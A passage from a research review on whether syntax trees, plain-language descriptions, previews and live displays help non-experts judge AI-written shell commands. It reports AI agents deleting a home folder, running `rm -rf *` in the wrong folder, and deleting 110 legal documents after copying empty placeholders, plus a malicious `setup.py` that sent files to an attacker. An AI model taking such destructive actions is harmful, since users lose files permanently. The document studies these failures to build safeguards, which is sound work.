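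The researchers tested the grammars on 8,653 commands from NL2Bash, covering its 20 most common utilities. They measured how many commands each grammar could parse. For each utility they also took 10 commands that had parsed and tried to rebuild them using only the panel. These are some of the results:

| Utility | Commands | Parsed | Rebuilt, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `xargs` | 849 | 100% | 9 |
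| `grep` | 611 | 95.7% | 8 |
| `sort` | 188 | 90.4% | 10 |
| `rsync` | 125 | 80.8% | 8 |
| `tail` | 65 | 64.6% | 7 |
| `head` | 70 | 52.9% | 10 |
| `find` | 5,162 | 81.7% | 0 |
| Average over all 20 utilities | | 89.8% | 9.0 |

A grammar written from documentation lacks whatever the documentation omits, which explains the low figures for `head` and `tail`. Both accept a bare number as a flag, as in `head -8` for the first eight lines, but their manual pages do not mention it. When the researchers added this rule by hand, the figures for both rose to about 97%.

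`find` failed in a different way. The grammar handled most commands, but none of the 10 could be rebuilt, because the panel offered more than 1,000 alternative forms of the command. There were so many because `find` expressions can contain other expressions, and GUIDE flattens a grammar into a list of forms, each with its own flags. Kasibatla and colleagues call the result unusable. They also suspect that their tests made the problem worse, since covering every odd way of writing a command adds rules, which clutter the panel.

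The average of 9.0 understates how much this matters for the collection they used. Half of the 20 failed rebuilds were `find` commands, and `find` accounts for 60% of the commands in the test. That share is higher than in everyday use because Lin and colleagues first collected only `find` commands as a trial. Still, a non-expert would want help with a utility like `find`.

A current model would probably write a better grammar for `find` than one from early 2025, but the display problem would remain. A panel with one button per flag would be manageable, but B and C would look identical because the same buttons would be on. To show the difference, a display would have to preserve the order of the flags, as the outline above does.

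AI-written grammars can also be wrong without looking wrong. The documentation of mandible, a small tool that builds trees from utilities' help text, describes "a confident, well-formed, wrong tree" as the failure that matters most. To guard against it, mandible shows the utility's own help text for whatever the user selects. This is sensible for programmers, but non-experts have to check one unfamiliar text against another.

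### What a tree leaves out

A correct tree shows which parts belong together, which program's output goes where, and, if the designer has kept the quotation marks, which text the shell will leave unchanged. It does not show what the user wanted the command to do. The expression trees for A and B are both correct and differ only in `-maxdepth 1`. To tell which command matches the request, a user would have to know that this flag keeps `find` out of subfolders and remember asking about "this folder". A plain-language description can at least include the words "and all its subfolders", which the user can compare with the request.

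Syntax trees also leave out some of the values a command will use because, as GNU's *Shell Operation* explains, Bash parses the line before it replaces variables, substitutions and wildcards. In the first example, the tree contains `$(date +%F)` instead of the date. For `rm -r "$folder"/*`, it contains the variable `folder` but not its value. If the variable is empty, the command tries to delete everything on the machine.

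The shell makes these replacements after it parses the line but before `find` parses its arguments, which makes `find`'s tree harder to draw. If the user leaves `*.log` unquoted, the shell's tree has one word there, but `find` may receive several, depending on the files in the folder. A program that draws the expression tree from the text has to either assume that the words will reach `find` unchanged or mark the places where they might not. Aliases cause trouble earlier, because Bash replaces them while it is still splitting the line into tokens, and a parser running outside the user's shell normally doesn't have their definitions.

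Bash can also carry out the parts of a command in a different order from the one in which they are written. `sort list.txt > list.txt` empties the file instead of sorting it in place, because Bash sets up the redirection, which clears `list.txt`, before `sort` can read it. The tree correctly attaches the redirection to `sort` but gives no sign of this problem.

### Evidence from users

None of this work tests whether a syntax tree helps a non-expert judge a shell command. Kasibatla and colleagues tested GUIDE on commands, and the novice in their paper is an invented example. Horowitz and Heer looked for formal studies of what people find difficult about shell scripts but found none.

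Horowitz and Heer ran a small study in which seven people with 1 to 20 years of shell experience carried out four tasks with ShellVis. The tool runs a script in a protected copy of the file system and shows what each line does, including its output and the files it changes. All seven found it helpful, and participants reported feeling safer and more confident. But ShellVis doesn't diagram the script's syntax, and none of the participants were non-experts.

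The nearest evidence about structure comes from Virk and Liu's data-analysis study, in which separating the steps of a description clearly helped marketing and sales professionals find a flaw. Those steps were in English, so the result supports something like the indented outline more than a diagram full of flags. A direct test would be easy to run. It would show people commands B and C as a shell tree, an expression tree or an outline, and ask which files each command would delete. The shell tree would probably help little more than the bare command, because it has the same nine words in the same order.

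## What the text of a command does not show

Back-translations and syntax trees both start from the text of a command, so they can protect a user only if that text contains what the user needs to decide whether to run it. It often does, but a command's effect can also depend on the current folder or the contents of another file. In those cases, even an exact description of the text can leave out the danger.

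### The same text with different results

The command `rm -rf *` deletes everything in the current folder except hidden files, but it does not name that folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an AI agent was trying to empty a subfolder called `Builds/Xcode`. After the user interrupted the agent, its shell lost track of the current folder, and the command ran in the project's main folder. A back-translation of the command would have been the same in either folder.

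The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever program is in the file `setup.py`. Many projects use a file of that name for installation, so the command looks routine. In one attack that Zhong and colleagues cite, the program in that file sent system files to an attacker's server. "Runs the Python program in `setup.py`" would accurately describe the command in both an ordinary installation and the attack. An explanation could also cover the contents of `setup.py`, but that file may run others. The command `cargo build`, for instance, compiles a program written in Rust and can also run scripts from outside packages that the program uses.

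Ordinary data can have the same effect. For their ShellVis study, Horowitz and Heer wrote a script of the kind an AI assistant might produce. It reads usernames from a list and runs this for each one:

`rm -rf "users/$LINE"`

The quotation marks and the folder are right, but the list contains a blank line. When the script reaches it, the command becomes `rm -rf "users/"` and deletes every user's folder. An expert could predict from the script what a blank line would do, but would have to open the list to know that there was one.

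In another case from Zhong and colleagues, the text of the command did show the danger. An agent tried to delete a file named `~`. In Bash, an unquoted `~` at the start of a word stands for the user's home folder, which usually holds most of their personal files, so the command deleted that folder instead. `rm -rf ~` means the same thing in every folder, and the description "deletes your home folder and everything in it" would have alarmed almost anyone. A careless describer might still have written "deletes the stray file called `~`". A better describer would avoid that mistake, but it still could not find the blank line in a list it had not seen.

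### 290 reports of misused files

Zhong and colleagues found these cases by collecting 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report faults in software. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. In 158 reports somebody had suffered harm, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers sorted 100 reports by hand to settle their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

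The user's review of the agent's actions was counted as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, so no explanation could have helped. Uninformative approval prompts were a factor in 31, and a few reports involved both.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the prompts are uninformative because they focus on commands instead of effects. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked permission to run a long line that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. A non-expert could easily have judged the change but would have struggled with the command. Some other prompt problems can be fixed by showing more of the command. According to another report, Codex displayed only the part of a command before `&&`.

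The counts can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because people post about disasters more than about prompts that worked, and nobody knows how many commands these agents ran in total. Catching a mistake early matters because 40% of the reports with a known outcome described a loss that was at least partly permanent.

### Trying a command without keeping the changes

Some utilities offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. `rsync`, which copies files between folders or machines, has one, but `find` does not. Janetakis, who writes about software development, instead runs `find` without `-delete`, checks the list of files, and then adds `-delete` to the end.

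This works for commands A and B but is misleading for command C, `find . -delete -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30`. Without `-delete`, C lists only old log files, exactly as B would. A user who was reassured by that list and then ran C as the AI system wrote it would lose everything in the folder. GNU's method, which replaces `-delete` with `-print` in the same position, would list everything and expose the mistake. A non-expert has no reason to expect the two methods to give different results.

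A more reliable preview runs the command itself and intercepts the changes. OSTechNix describes an older tool, `maybe`, which records and blocks requests to change the file system. If one step of a command should create a file that the next step needs, the file will not be there, because `maybe` blocked its creation.

Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, present a Linux program that avoids this problem. The user types `try` in front of a command, and the command runs on a layered view of the file system:

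- When the command reads a file, Linux looks in a temporary folder first and then among the real files.
- When the command creates or changes a file, the new version goes into the temporary folder.
- When the command deletes a file, Linux puts a marker in the temporary folder that hides the real file from the command.

The command can therefore see its own changes, but the real files stay as they were. When the command finishes, `try` lists the changes and lets the user apply all, some or none of them. It applies the stored changes instead of running the command again, so the user gets what they approved.

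Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a script that a language model wrote to clean up the folder containing it:

`rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*`

The middle part is supposed to find the script's folder. If the user starts the script in certain ways, `cd` fails and that part produces nothing, so `rm` tries to delete everything on the machine that the user is allowed to delete. An expert might work this out from the text with some effort. With `try`, the user sees `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`.

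The researchers also compared `try` with the built-in dry runs of five utilities. `try` found the same effects, except that it reported a renamed file as one deletion and one creation. It also detected changes to a log file that `rsync`'s dry run left out. It took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for the built-in dry runs. The researchers designed `try` to protect against accidents, not to contain a program that deliberately tries to escape.

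### Previews of commands A, B and C

In the small folder from the running example, a preview would list these changes:

| Command | Changes listed |
|---|---|
| A | `app.log` deleted |
| B | `app.log` deleted, `archive/app.log` deleted |
| C | `app.log`, `late.log`, `new.log`, `notes.txt` and the `archive` folder deleted |

The preview makes C's mistake obvious, because a user who asked to delete log files can object to losing `notes.txt` without knowing anything about `find`. It also prevents the misreading that makes C's text look safe, since the user doesn't have to interpret the order of the flags.

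The list for B includes `archive/app.log`, a file the user could lose. A description cannot show this, because "and all its subfolders" only covers where the command will look. Someone who had never thought about subfolders may find the file name easier to judge. But in a folder without subfolders, A and B would produce identical lists.

The preview should include dates as well as names, because the user also asked for files "more than 30 days old". If the system had written `-mtime -30` in command A by mistake, the preview would list `new.log`, and the user could not tell from the name that the file is two days old. The preview could also mention old logs that the command would not delete, such as `APP.LOG`, since a list of deletions does not include files that the command missed.

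In the examples from Lamprou and colleagues, a deleted folder takes up one line, however many files it contains. For C, "`archive` and the 1 file in it" would be more useful than "`archive`", and the file count would matter much more for a folder of 5,000 photographs.

### Watching code as it runs

A preview of the final result may not show where a longer script went wrong. Live programming tools run code as someone writes it and display intermediate results beside each line. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people judge Python code written by AI.

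The 17 participants were 15 students and two professional engineers, all of whom used Python at least occasionally. Eight had the live display. The other nine could run the code and see its output, but had to add instructions to print anything else. In each of the two main tasks, participants had ten minutes and five AI suggestions. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, with ties going to the pair that came first alphabetically. None of the suggestions was entirely right. The other was to calculate statistics about dogs from a table, and two of the suggestions were right.

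All six failures were among people without the display. Three accepted code that handled ties wrongly, and on the other task three ran out of time before deciding which suggestions worked. Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that the display leads to more accurate judgements. The difference was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206), so the study only weakly supports this conclusion, though it is plausible.

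One person who accepted the faulty code said that its comments had influenced the choice. One comment falsely claimed that the code resolved ties alphabetically. An incorrect back-translation of a shell command can mislead people in the same way, even those who can read the code. Five of the eight people with the display found the mistake by noticing that several pairs in the sample text happened to have the same count. A text without ties would have hidden the mistake, just as a folder without subfolders hides the difference between A and B.

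ShellVis extends live programming to shell scripts. Unlike a Python calculation, a shell script may delete files each time it runs, so ShellVis runs it on a simulated copy of the file system, using layers much as `try` does. Every time the user saves the script, ShellVis starts again from the original files.

ShellVis stores changes in two layers so that it can show which line caused each change. Each command writes to the upper layer. When the command finishes, ShellVis records the changes in that layer, moves them to the lower layer and clears the upper layer for the next command. It displays the changes and any output beside the line that produced them. If a script repeats some lines for many files, the user can move a slider to see what happened to each file.

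In Horowitz and Heer's example, a script sorts photos by year, using `mv` to move each one to a folder such as `2022`. The folder does not exist yet, so `mv` renames the first photo to `2022`, and the next photo from that year overwrites it. ShellVis shows a file called `2022` where the user expected a folder, without harming the real photos.

The seven participants in the ShellVis study, all men aged 28 to 42 with at least a year's shell experience, saw a demonstration and then worked on four tasks:

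- renaming text files to the titles on their first lines, some of which contained spaces
- checking the script that deletes users' folders
- working out what an unfamiliar command does to a log
- multiplying together the numbers of lines in several files

Participants could search the web but not use AI assistants. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The line-by-line display and file protection both averaged 5.0 for helpfulness, and ShellVis averaged 4.9 for usefulness in their own work. Having to look at a separate window was less popular, at 3.4.

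The participants liked ShellVis, but the study had no control group, so their ratings don't measure whether it helped anyone catch more mistakes. Horowitz and Heer also chose tasks that used its features. Participants felt safer than they would have been on their own machines. The prototype protects files that a script refers to by their location relative to the current folder, but a script that gives a file's full path can still change the real file.

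Horowitz and Heer warn against drawing conclusions about novices from this study, and doubt that someone without shell experience would have done well on the tasks. They hope that safe experimentation could help beginners learn. Helping beginners learn is different from helping someone who will never learn the shell decide whether to accept one command.

### Limits of showing effects

The layered file system protects only files. If a command sends a message or deletes an account on a remote server, previewing it still sends the message or deletes the account. Secrets are a particular problem because sending a password to a stranger changes no file and so would not appear in the list. Leaks made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in Zhong and colleagues' collection. `try` has an option that cuts off the network, but a command that needs a download will then fail before the user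 sees what it would have done next.

ShellVis cannot simulate an arbitrary server because it cannot predict how the server would reply. Horowitz and Heer suggest stopping before each network request and showing it to the user, who could allow it, cancel it or supply a made-up reply so that the script can continue. Few non-experts could write such a reply, but they could judge some requests. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, nearly all the students were unhappy that the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Users can easily check an email by reading it, but most network requests are harder to check because they are written for machines.

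Previews also take time. A back-translation can appear before the command runs, but a preview has to wait for the command to finish. The photo script takes about half a second on its own and 3.5 seconds in ShellVis. Much of that delay comes from the prototype's design, but a command that spends an hour converting videos would take about an hour to preview even if the tool added no delay. Horowitz and Heer suggest testing such scripts on only some of the files. That would be faster, but it could miss the one input that causes trouble, such as the blank line in the list of users.

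Some commands change thousands of files, and a long list of changes can be a warning. Lamprou and colleagues say that people using `try` often rejected changes because there were more than they expected or because some were outside the expected folder. These users were mostly colleagues and students, who knew what to expect. For everyone else, an add-on gives the list to a language model and asks for a plain-language summary with the most important changes first. This summary back-translates the command's effects instead of its text, and like a back-translation of the text, it can leave out something important. A program could reduce the risk by counting the files in each folder and always listing certain changes, such as deletions, separately.

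The hardest problem is that a user may see a change and not know what it means. A preview of `python3 setup.py` might list `.bashrc` as modified, a name that a non-expert may not recognize. Bash runs the commands in that file whenever the user opens a new terminal window, so a harmful change to it could keep causing damage.

Users can misjudge a command even when they know the files it affects. In one of the reports from Zhong and colleagues, an agent copied 110 legal documents to a new place and deleted the originals. The copies were empty because the files it had copied were only placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud. A preview would probably have shown 110 new files and 110 deletions, which is what moving documents normally looks like. To notice the problem, the user would have needed to see that the new files had a size of zero.

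Zhong and colleagues tested how well an AI agent, Claude Code, could interpret lists of effects, using 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command secretly did damage. Without the lists, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks. With a list of changes after each command, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, one installation script replaced the project's settings with standard ones, and the agent considered this normal. The researchers note that a user could have rejected those changes, but they did not test whether anyone would. A non-expert could well accept them for the same reason the agent did.

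Studies differ on how well checking results by eye works. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study of people who program for their own purposes in which looking through the data worked as a check, and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends showing which files an action will touch and how it will change them, but leaves for future research whether such previews improve people's decisions or only their confidence.

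## Whether explanations improve people's judgement

People can approve a wrong command even when the description or preview they see is accurate, so researchers have to study people's decisions to find out whether these explanations help. They have done this for many kinds of AI output, including code, but hardly at all for shell commands.

### What counts as better judgement

Someone deciding whether to run a command can approve one that is wrong (a wrong approval) or reject one that would have worked (a false rejection). Confidence matters too, because a person who feels unsure can ask for help or try the command on a copy of the folder. People's confidence is well calibrated if they are right about nine times in ten when they say they are 90% sure. Studies should also measure how long the decision takes, since few people will spend two minutes reading before every command.

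Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can rise even when users approve more wrong commands. Suppose 10 of every 100 commands are wrong. Without an explanation, a user approves 90% of the right commands and 50% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, the user approves 98% and 60%. Overall accuracy rises from 86% to about 92%, but the number of wrong commands approved also rises, from 5 to 6.

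| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right commands approved | 81 | 88.2 |
| False rejections | 9 | 1.8 |
| Wrong commands rejected | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong approvals | 5 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 92.2% |

The user rejects about seven fewer correct commands but runs one more wrong one. Accuracy rises because correct commands are nine times as common as wrong ones. But the change does more harm than good if a wrong approval is more than 7.2 times as harmful as a false rejection. A false rejection may take a minute of rewording to fix, while a user who approves command C loses everything in the folder.

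A user who approved every command without reading it would be 90% accurate, which beats the 86% of the user who tries to judge. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, designed a measure that avoids this problem. They sort a model's answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether judges who see only the answer get the verdict right. They then show judges the model's justification as well, and average the accuracy in the four groups:

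balanced score = (R₁ + R₂ + W₁ + W₂) ÷ 4

R₁ is the accuracy on right answers that judges also recognised without the justification, and R₂ is the accuracy on right answers that they had mistakenly rejected. W₁ and W₂ are the corresponding accuracies for wrong answers. Someone who approves everything gets 1, 1, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. A simpler version averages the accuracy on right commands and the accuracy on wrong ones. In the example above, this average falls from 70% to 69%.

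Zhu and colleagues also had 19 undergraduates judge a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference is about four judgements out of 152 in each condition, so the working made little or no difference.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a measure of overall accuracy can leave out. The researchers asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the detail, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

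| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong details accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right details rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong details as people with the full article. The AI explanation group was just as confident and took about half the time. The rates for wrong and right details are approximations calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

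This was a hard test for explanations, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every detail, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes objected but often produced an argument for a false claim. Participants had heard that "a different AI" would check the answer, which made the argument look like an independent opinion. A describer that is given the user's request and rewords it instead of describing the command could mislead people in a similar way.

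### Persuasion and the cost of checking

Researchers have offered two main accounts of why people accept wrong answers from AI systems even when they have an explanation. One is that an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right. The other is that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier.

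The best-known evidence for persuasion is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Earlier studies had mostly used AI systems that were much better than people, so participants could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues instead chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions.

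Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence in that answer. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer, and for logic questions was a short argument written by a person. Each condition had about 100 participants, who found out after every question whether they had been right.

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, people averaged 89% accuracy when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. However, on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

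Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the answer there improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could easily see those mistakes, and so may have learned to rely on the AI less. Someone who runs command C would learn to rely on the AI less only after losing files.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people's overreliance on an AI depends on how much effort it takes to check its answers. In five studies, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong answers. When the AI gave a wrong exit, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could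 see the mistake.

The studies varied the effort of checking and the reward for it:

- **Harder mazes.** Highlighting the AI's path reduced wrong approvals in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, where people could more easily find the exit themselves.
- **Harder explanations.** Some people got the path in words, such as "left, left, up, right". They accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation.
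- **Obvious mistakes.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.
- **Higher pay.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In the last study, people also valued explanations more when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to understand.

Neither account explains all of these results. The written paths did not make people accept more wrong exits, which they should have done if explanations always persuade people. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people given explanations did worse on the questions the AI got wrong. That should not happen if only the effort of checking matters, because a useless explanation would then leave people no worse off. Both effects are probably real, and their balance depends on how easily people can see from the explanation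 that something is wrong.

Later tests mostly fit this view. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes that work and says this happened with both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A source gives the reader something to check, and a contradiction is a visible mistake, like the path through the wall.

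The three passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment also made checking easier, since people no longer had to search the article. The AI explanation told people what to conclude, so they could skip the checking. In *XSearch* (2026), programmers picked which of five pieces of code matched a request. Some saw highlights that linked phrases in the request to the corresponding parts of each piece. Intermediate programmers with the highlights were 85% accurate, which was better than experts without them. Because one of the five was always right, the study did not test whether people would reject all the code if none of it matched.

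Making people generally more suspicious works less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and made numerical estimates with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlights on words the model generated with low confidence, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but generally did not help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

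Zhu and colleagues tested whether justifications help catch errors, using language models as judges in place of people. The judges caught more errors when a justification included new information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, but not when only its style changed. Training a model on people's preferences may also make its mistakes harder to catch. Before this training, one small model's justifications led judges to reject 71.7% of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that they would otherwise have accepted. After it, they rejected 60.2%, perhaps because the model had learned to sound better.

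For shell commands, the cost account suggests putting the surprising part of a description where people will see it. "Deletes everything in this folder" shows the effect of command C at a glance, as the blue line showed the path through the maze. A list that explains each flag is more like "left, left, up, right", because the reader has to assemble the meaning. But people in the maze study could see the walls, so they could check the path. A non-expert cannot check a description against the command, so if the describer misreads C as deleting only old logs, the command will seem safe to the reader.

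### Programmers who read comments on AI-written checks

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to back-translation. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result has some property and stops the program with an error if it does not. Some researchers have proposed that AI systems write assertions alongside programs, so that programmers can review one line instead of the whole program. This works only if programmers can tell a right assertion from a wrong one.

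All 86 participants knew Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each saw ten of the experiment's 26 short functions, along with a description of what each function should do and an AI-written assertion about its result. The experiment had one correct and one incorrect assertion for each function. The assertion came with either no comment or a plain-English comment that was exact, over-specified, under-specified or incorrect. Participants had to say whether the assertion was correct, how completely it covered the function's behaviour, and how confident they were.

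Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. At these rates, if 10 of 100 assertions were wrong, people would approve about 5 of the wrong ones and reject about 23 of the right ones. Participants' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion looked reasonable, but it required the number 1 to appear twice in the result if it appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the people who saw it recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the right assertion accepted it.

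People who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for people who missed it. On correct assertions, people who judged correctly took almost the same time as people who didn't. This fits the idea that finding a mistake takes extra effort, which some people do not make.

Kaufman and colleagues predicted before collecting the data that comments would help. They found no overall benefit, and even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment. People spent about 20 seconds longer when they had an exact comment, perhaps because they were comparing it with the assertion.

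Under-specified comments, which leave something out, did some harm. The odds of a correct judgement were about 42% lower with them than with exact comments. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the evidence is not very strong because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for it. Accuracy was also lower with under-specified comments (54.3%) than with no comment (62.7%), but this difference may be due to chance. People were more confident with under-specified comments than with none (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99), and this result is better supported (p = 0.005). There is no comparable result for over-specified or incorrect comments.

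That type matters most for shell commands, because descriptions of Bash seem to go wrong most often by leaving something out. An under-specified description of command B, such as "deletes `.log` files last changed at least 31 days ago", contains nothing false to make a reader suspicious, so it could well make people more confident in a command they should reject.

Ten other developers thought aloud while each judged five assertions, all with exact comments. They did best when they could compare the assertion with the function's description one condition at a time, which is how one noticed that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". They relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and were wrong in seven of those. A non-expert would also compare a request with a description one condition at a time, and this should work when each part of the request has a counterpart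 in the description.

Unlike non-experts, the programmers could read the assertion itself, so an exact comment told them little they could not work out. Because a non-expert may understand only the description of a command, the lack of any benefit from exact comments is weak evidence against back-translation. The overconfidence is more worrying, because a non-expert has even less chance of noticing what a description leaves out. Neither years of programming nor knowledge of Python predicted how well the programmers judged.

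### Non-programmers who read accurate descriptions

The marketing and sales professionals in Virk and Liu's study were much more like the users of a shell assistant. They had no professional experience of programming or data science, and they saw only a description of what the AI's code did, not the code itself. Virk and Liu corrected the descriptions by hand to make them accurate and complete, so errors or omissions in the descriptions could not explain why participants missed flaws.

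Ten people took part in the first survey. Each read eight analyses of a television company's sales and listed anything wrong with them. They first had to restate the AI's method in their own words, to make sure they read carefully. They could also earn a bonus and were repeatedly warned about mistakes, so carelessness or blind trust is unlikely to explain the results.

Even so, no flaw was obvious to all ten people. Many were each spotted by only one person, and nobody spotted some that could have led to a bad business decision. For example, the AI's search for the best way to increase sales left out spending more than in the past on things like advertising. Nobody pointed this out, although it takes no technical knowledge to notice. Most people also didn't mention holidays when the AI tried to explain sudden peaks in sales.

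Participants often discussed the method in general terms and approved of it without examining the steps. Some wanted to see results instead, and a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A few objections were mistaken, such as the view that a model should have more data for testing than for training. People who raise mistaken objections to commands would reject good ones, but the study could not measure this kind of error because every analysis contained at least one flaw.

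In the second survey, 18 new participants each read four analyses in numbered steps and four that also gave two alternatives for every step. The numbered steps did not help much, except with the price that the AI had tested at only one value. On three tasks, people found more flaws with the steps alone than with the alternatives added. On the four tasks where the alternatives did best, people found different flaws from the ones the alternatives pointed to, so the alternatives may just have made them think harder. With only nine people for each version of each task, chance could also explain much of the difference.

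Judging an analysis is harder than judging command B. Participants had to decide whether a method was good without being told what a good one would look like, whereas the user of a shell assistant can compare the description with their own request. But if the user never thought about subfolders, they have to decide whether the command should search them, which is much like deciding whether a company should spend more on advertising.

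### Beginners and AI-written code

If descriptions have such limits, users might do better to learn to read code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. The students read a description of what a function should do and predicted its results for three inputs. They then read an AI-written version of the function and predicted what that code would return. Half of the functions contained mistakes, and the researchers had told the students that some might.

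The students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions. They did significantly worse on faulty code than on correct code. Even when they understood the description, they got the code wrong more often than right. More than half came across Python features they did not know. Comments in the code had no clear effect, and a few students complained that there were too many or too few.

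In many of their mistakes, the students seem to have predicted what the code was supposed to do, not what it did. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same answer for the code as for the description, although the code did something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work. Someone who reads command C as "delete the old logs" makes the same mistake. One programming course is evidently not enough to prevent it, and most users of a shell assistant will not have taken one.

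Half of the students sensed at least once that the code was wrong but could not predict what it would do. Sensing an error would often be enough to reject a shell command, so the measure may understate how well the students could decide what to approve or reject.

Students who had grown up speaking only languages other than English predicted 68% of the results correctly from the English descriptions, compared with 88% for those who had grown up speaking only English. Language models can describe a command in many languages, so a shell assistant should at least use the language of the request. All 32 students found the examples of inputs and results useful, but six did not find the descriptions clear. This is a reason to show users a few affected files along with the text.

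### Error messages that people like better

Python's error messages can be cryptic, and language models can rewrite them in plainer English. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 people with some Python experience a short program containing one mistake. Each person saw the standard error message, a brief practical rewrite, or a longer rewrite that also explained the likely cause. They had three attempts to fix the program.

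People found the brief rewrites clearer and less demanding than the standard messages. They also rated the longer rewrites better on several points, though experienced people found them wordy. But neither kind of rewrite significantly improved people's success at fixing the program. Moraru and colleagues conclude that explanations that feel better do not necessarily make people more effective.

However, their results do not rule out a real benefit. Overall, 60% of participants fixed the program with the standard message, 71% with the brief rewrite, and 73% with the longer one. With about 35 people in each group, a study could easily miss an improvement of this size. The less skilled participants, who most needed help, showed less sign of improving. Among them, 46% succeeded with the standard message, 54% with the brief rewrite, and 42% with the longer one. Moraru and colleagues also cite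 a much larger randomised study in which messages written by a GPT model reduced the number of extra attempts people needed.

For one program, the standard message pointed to the wrong line and the rewrites pointed to the right one. Among the more skilled participants who worked on it, 2 of 6 succeeded with the standard message and 9 of 11 with a rewrite. The samples are small, but the result agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that new information helps more than new wording. A description that restates a command's flags in friendlier words may get good ratings without helping anyone reject command C.

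### How far the results apply to shell commands

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether explanations of shell commands help non-experts approve correct commands and reject wrong ones. The studies of Raconteur (Deng and colleagues), ShellVis (Horowitz and Heer) and GUIDE (Kasibatla and colleagues) did not measure such decisions, so the evidence for or against explaining commands comes from studies of other tasks.

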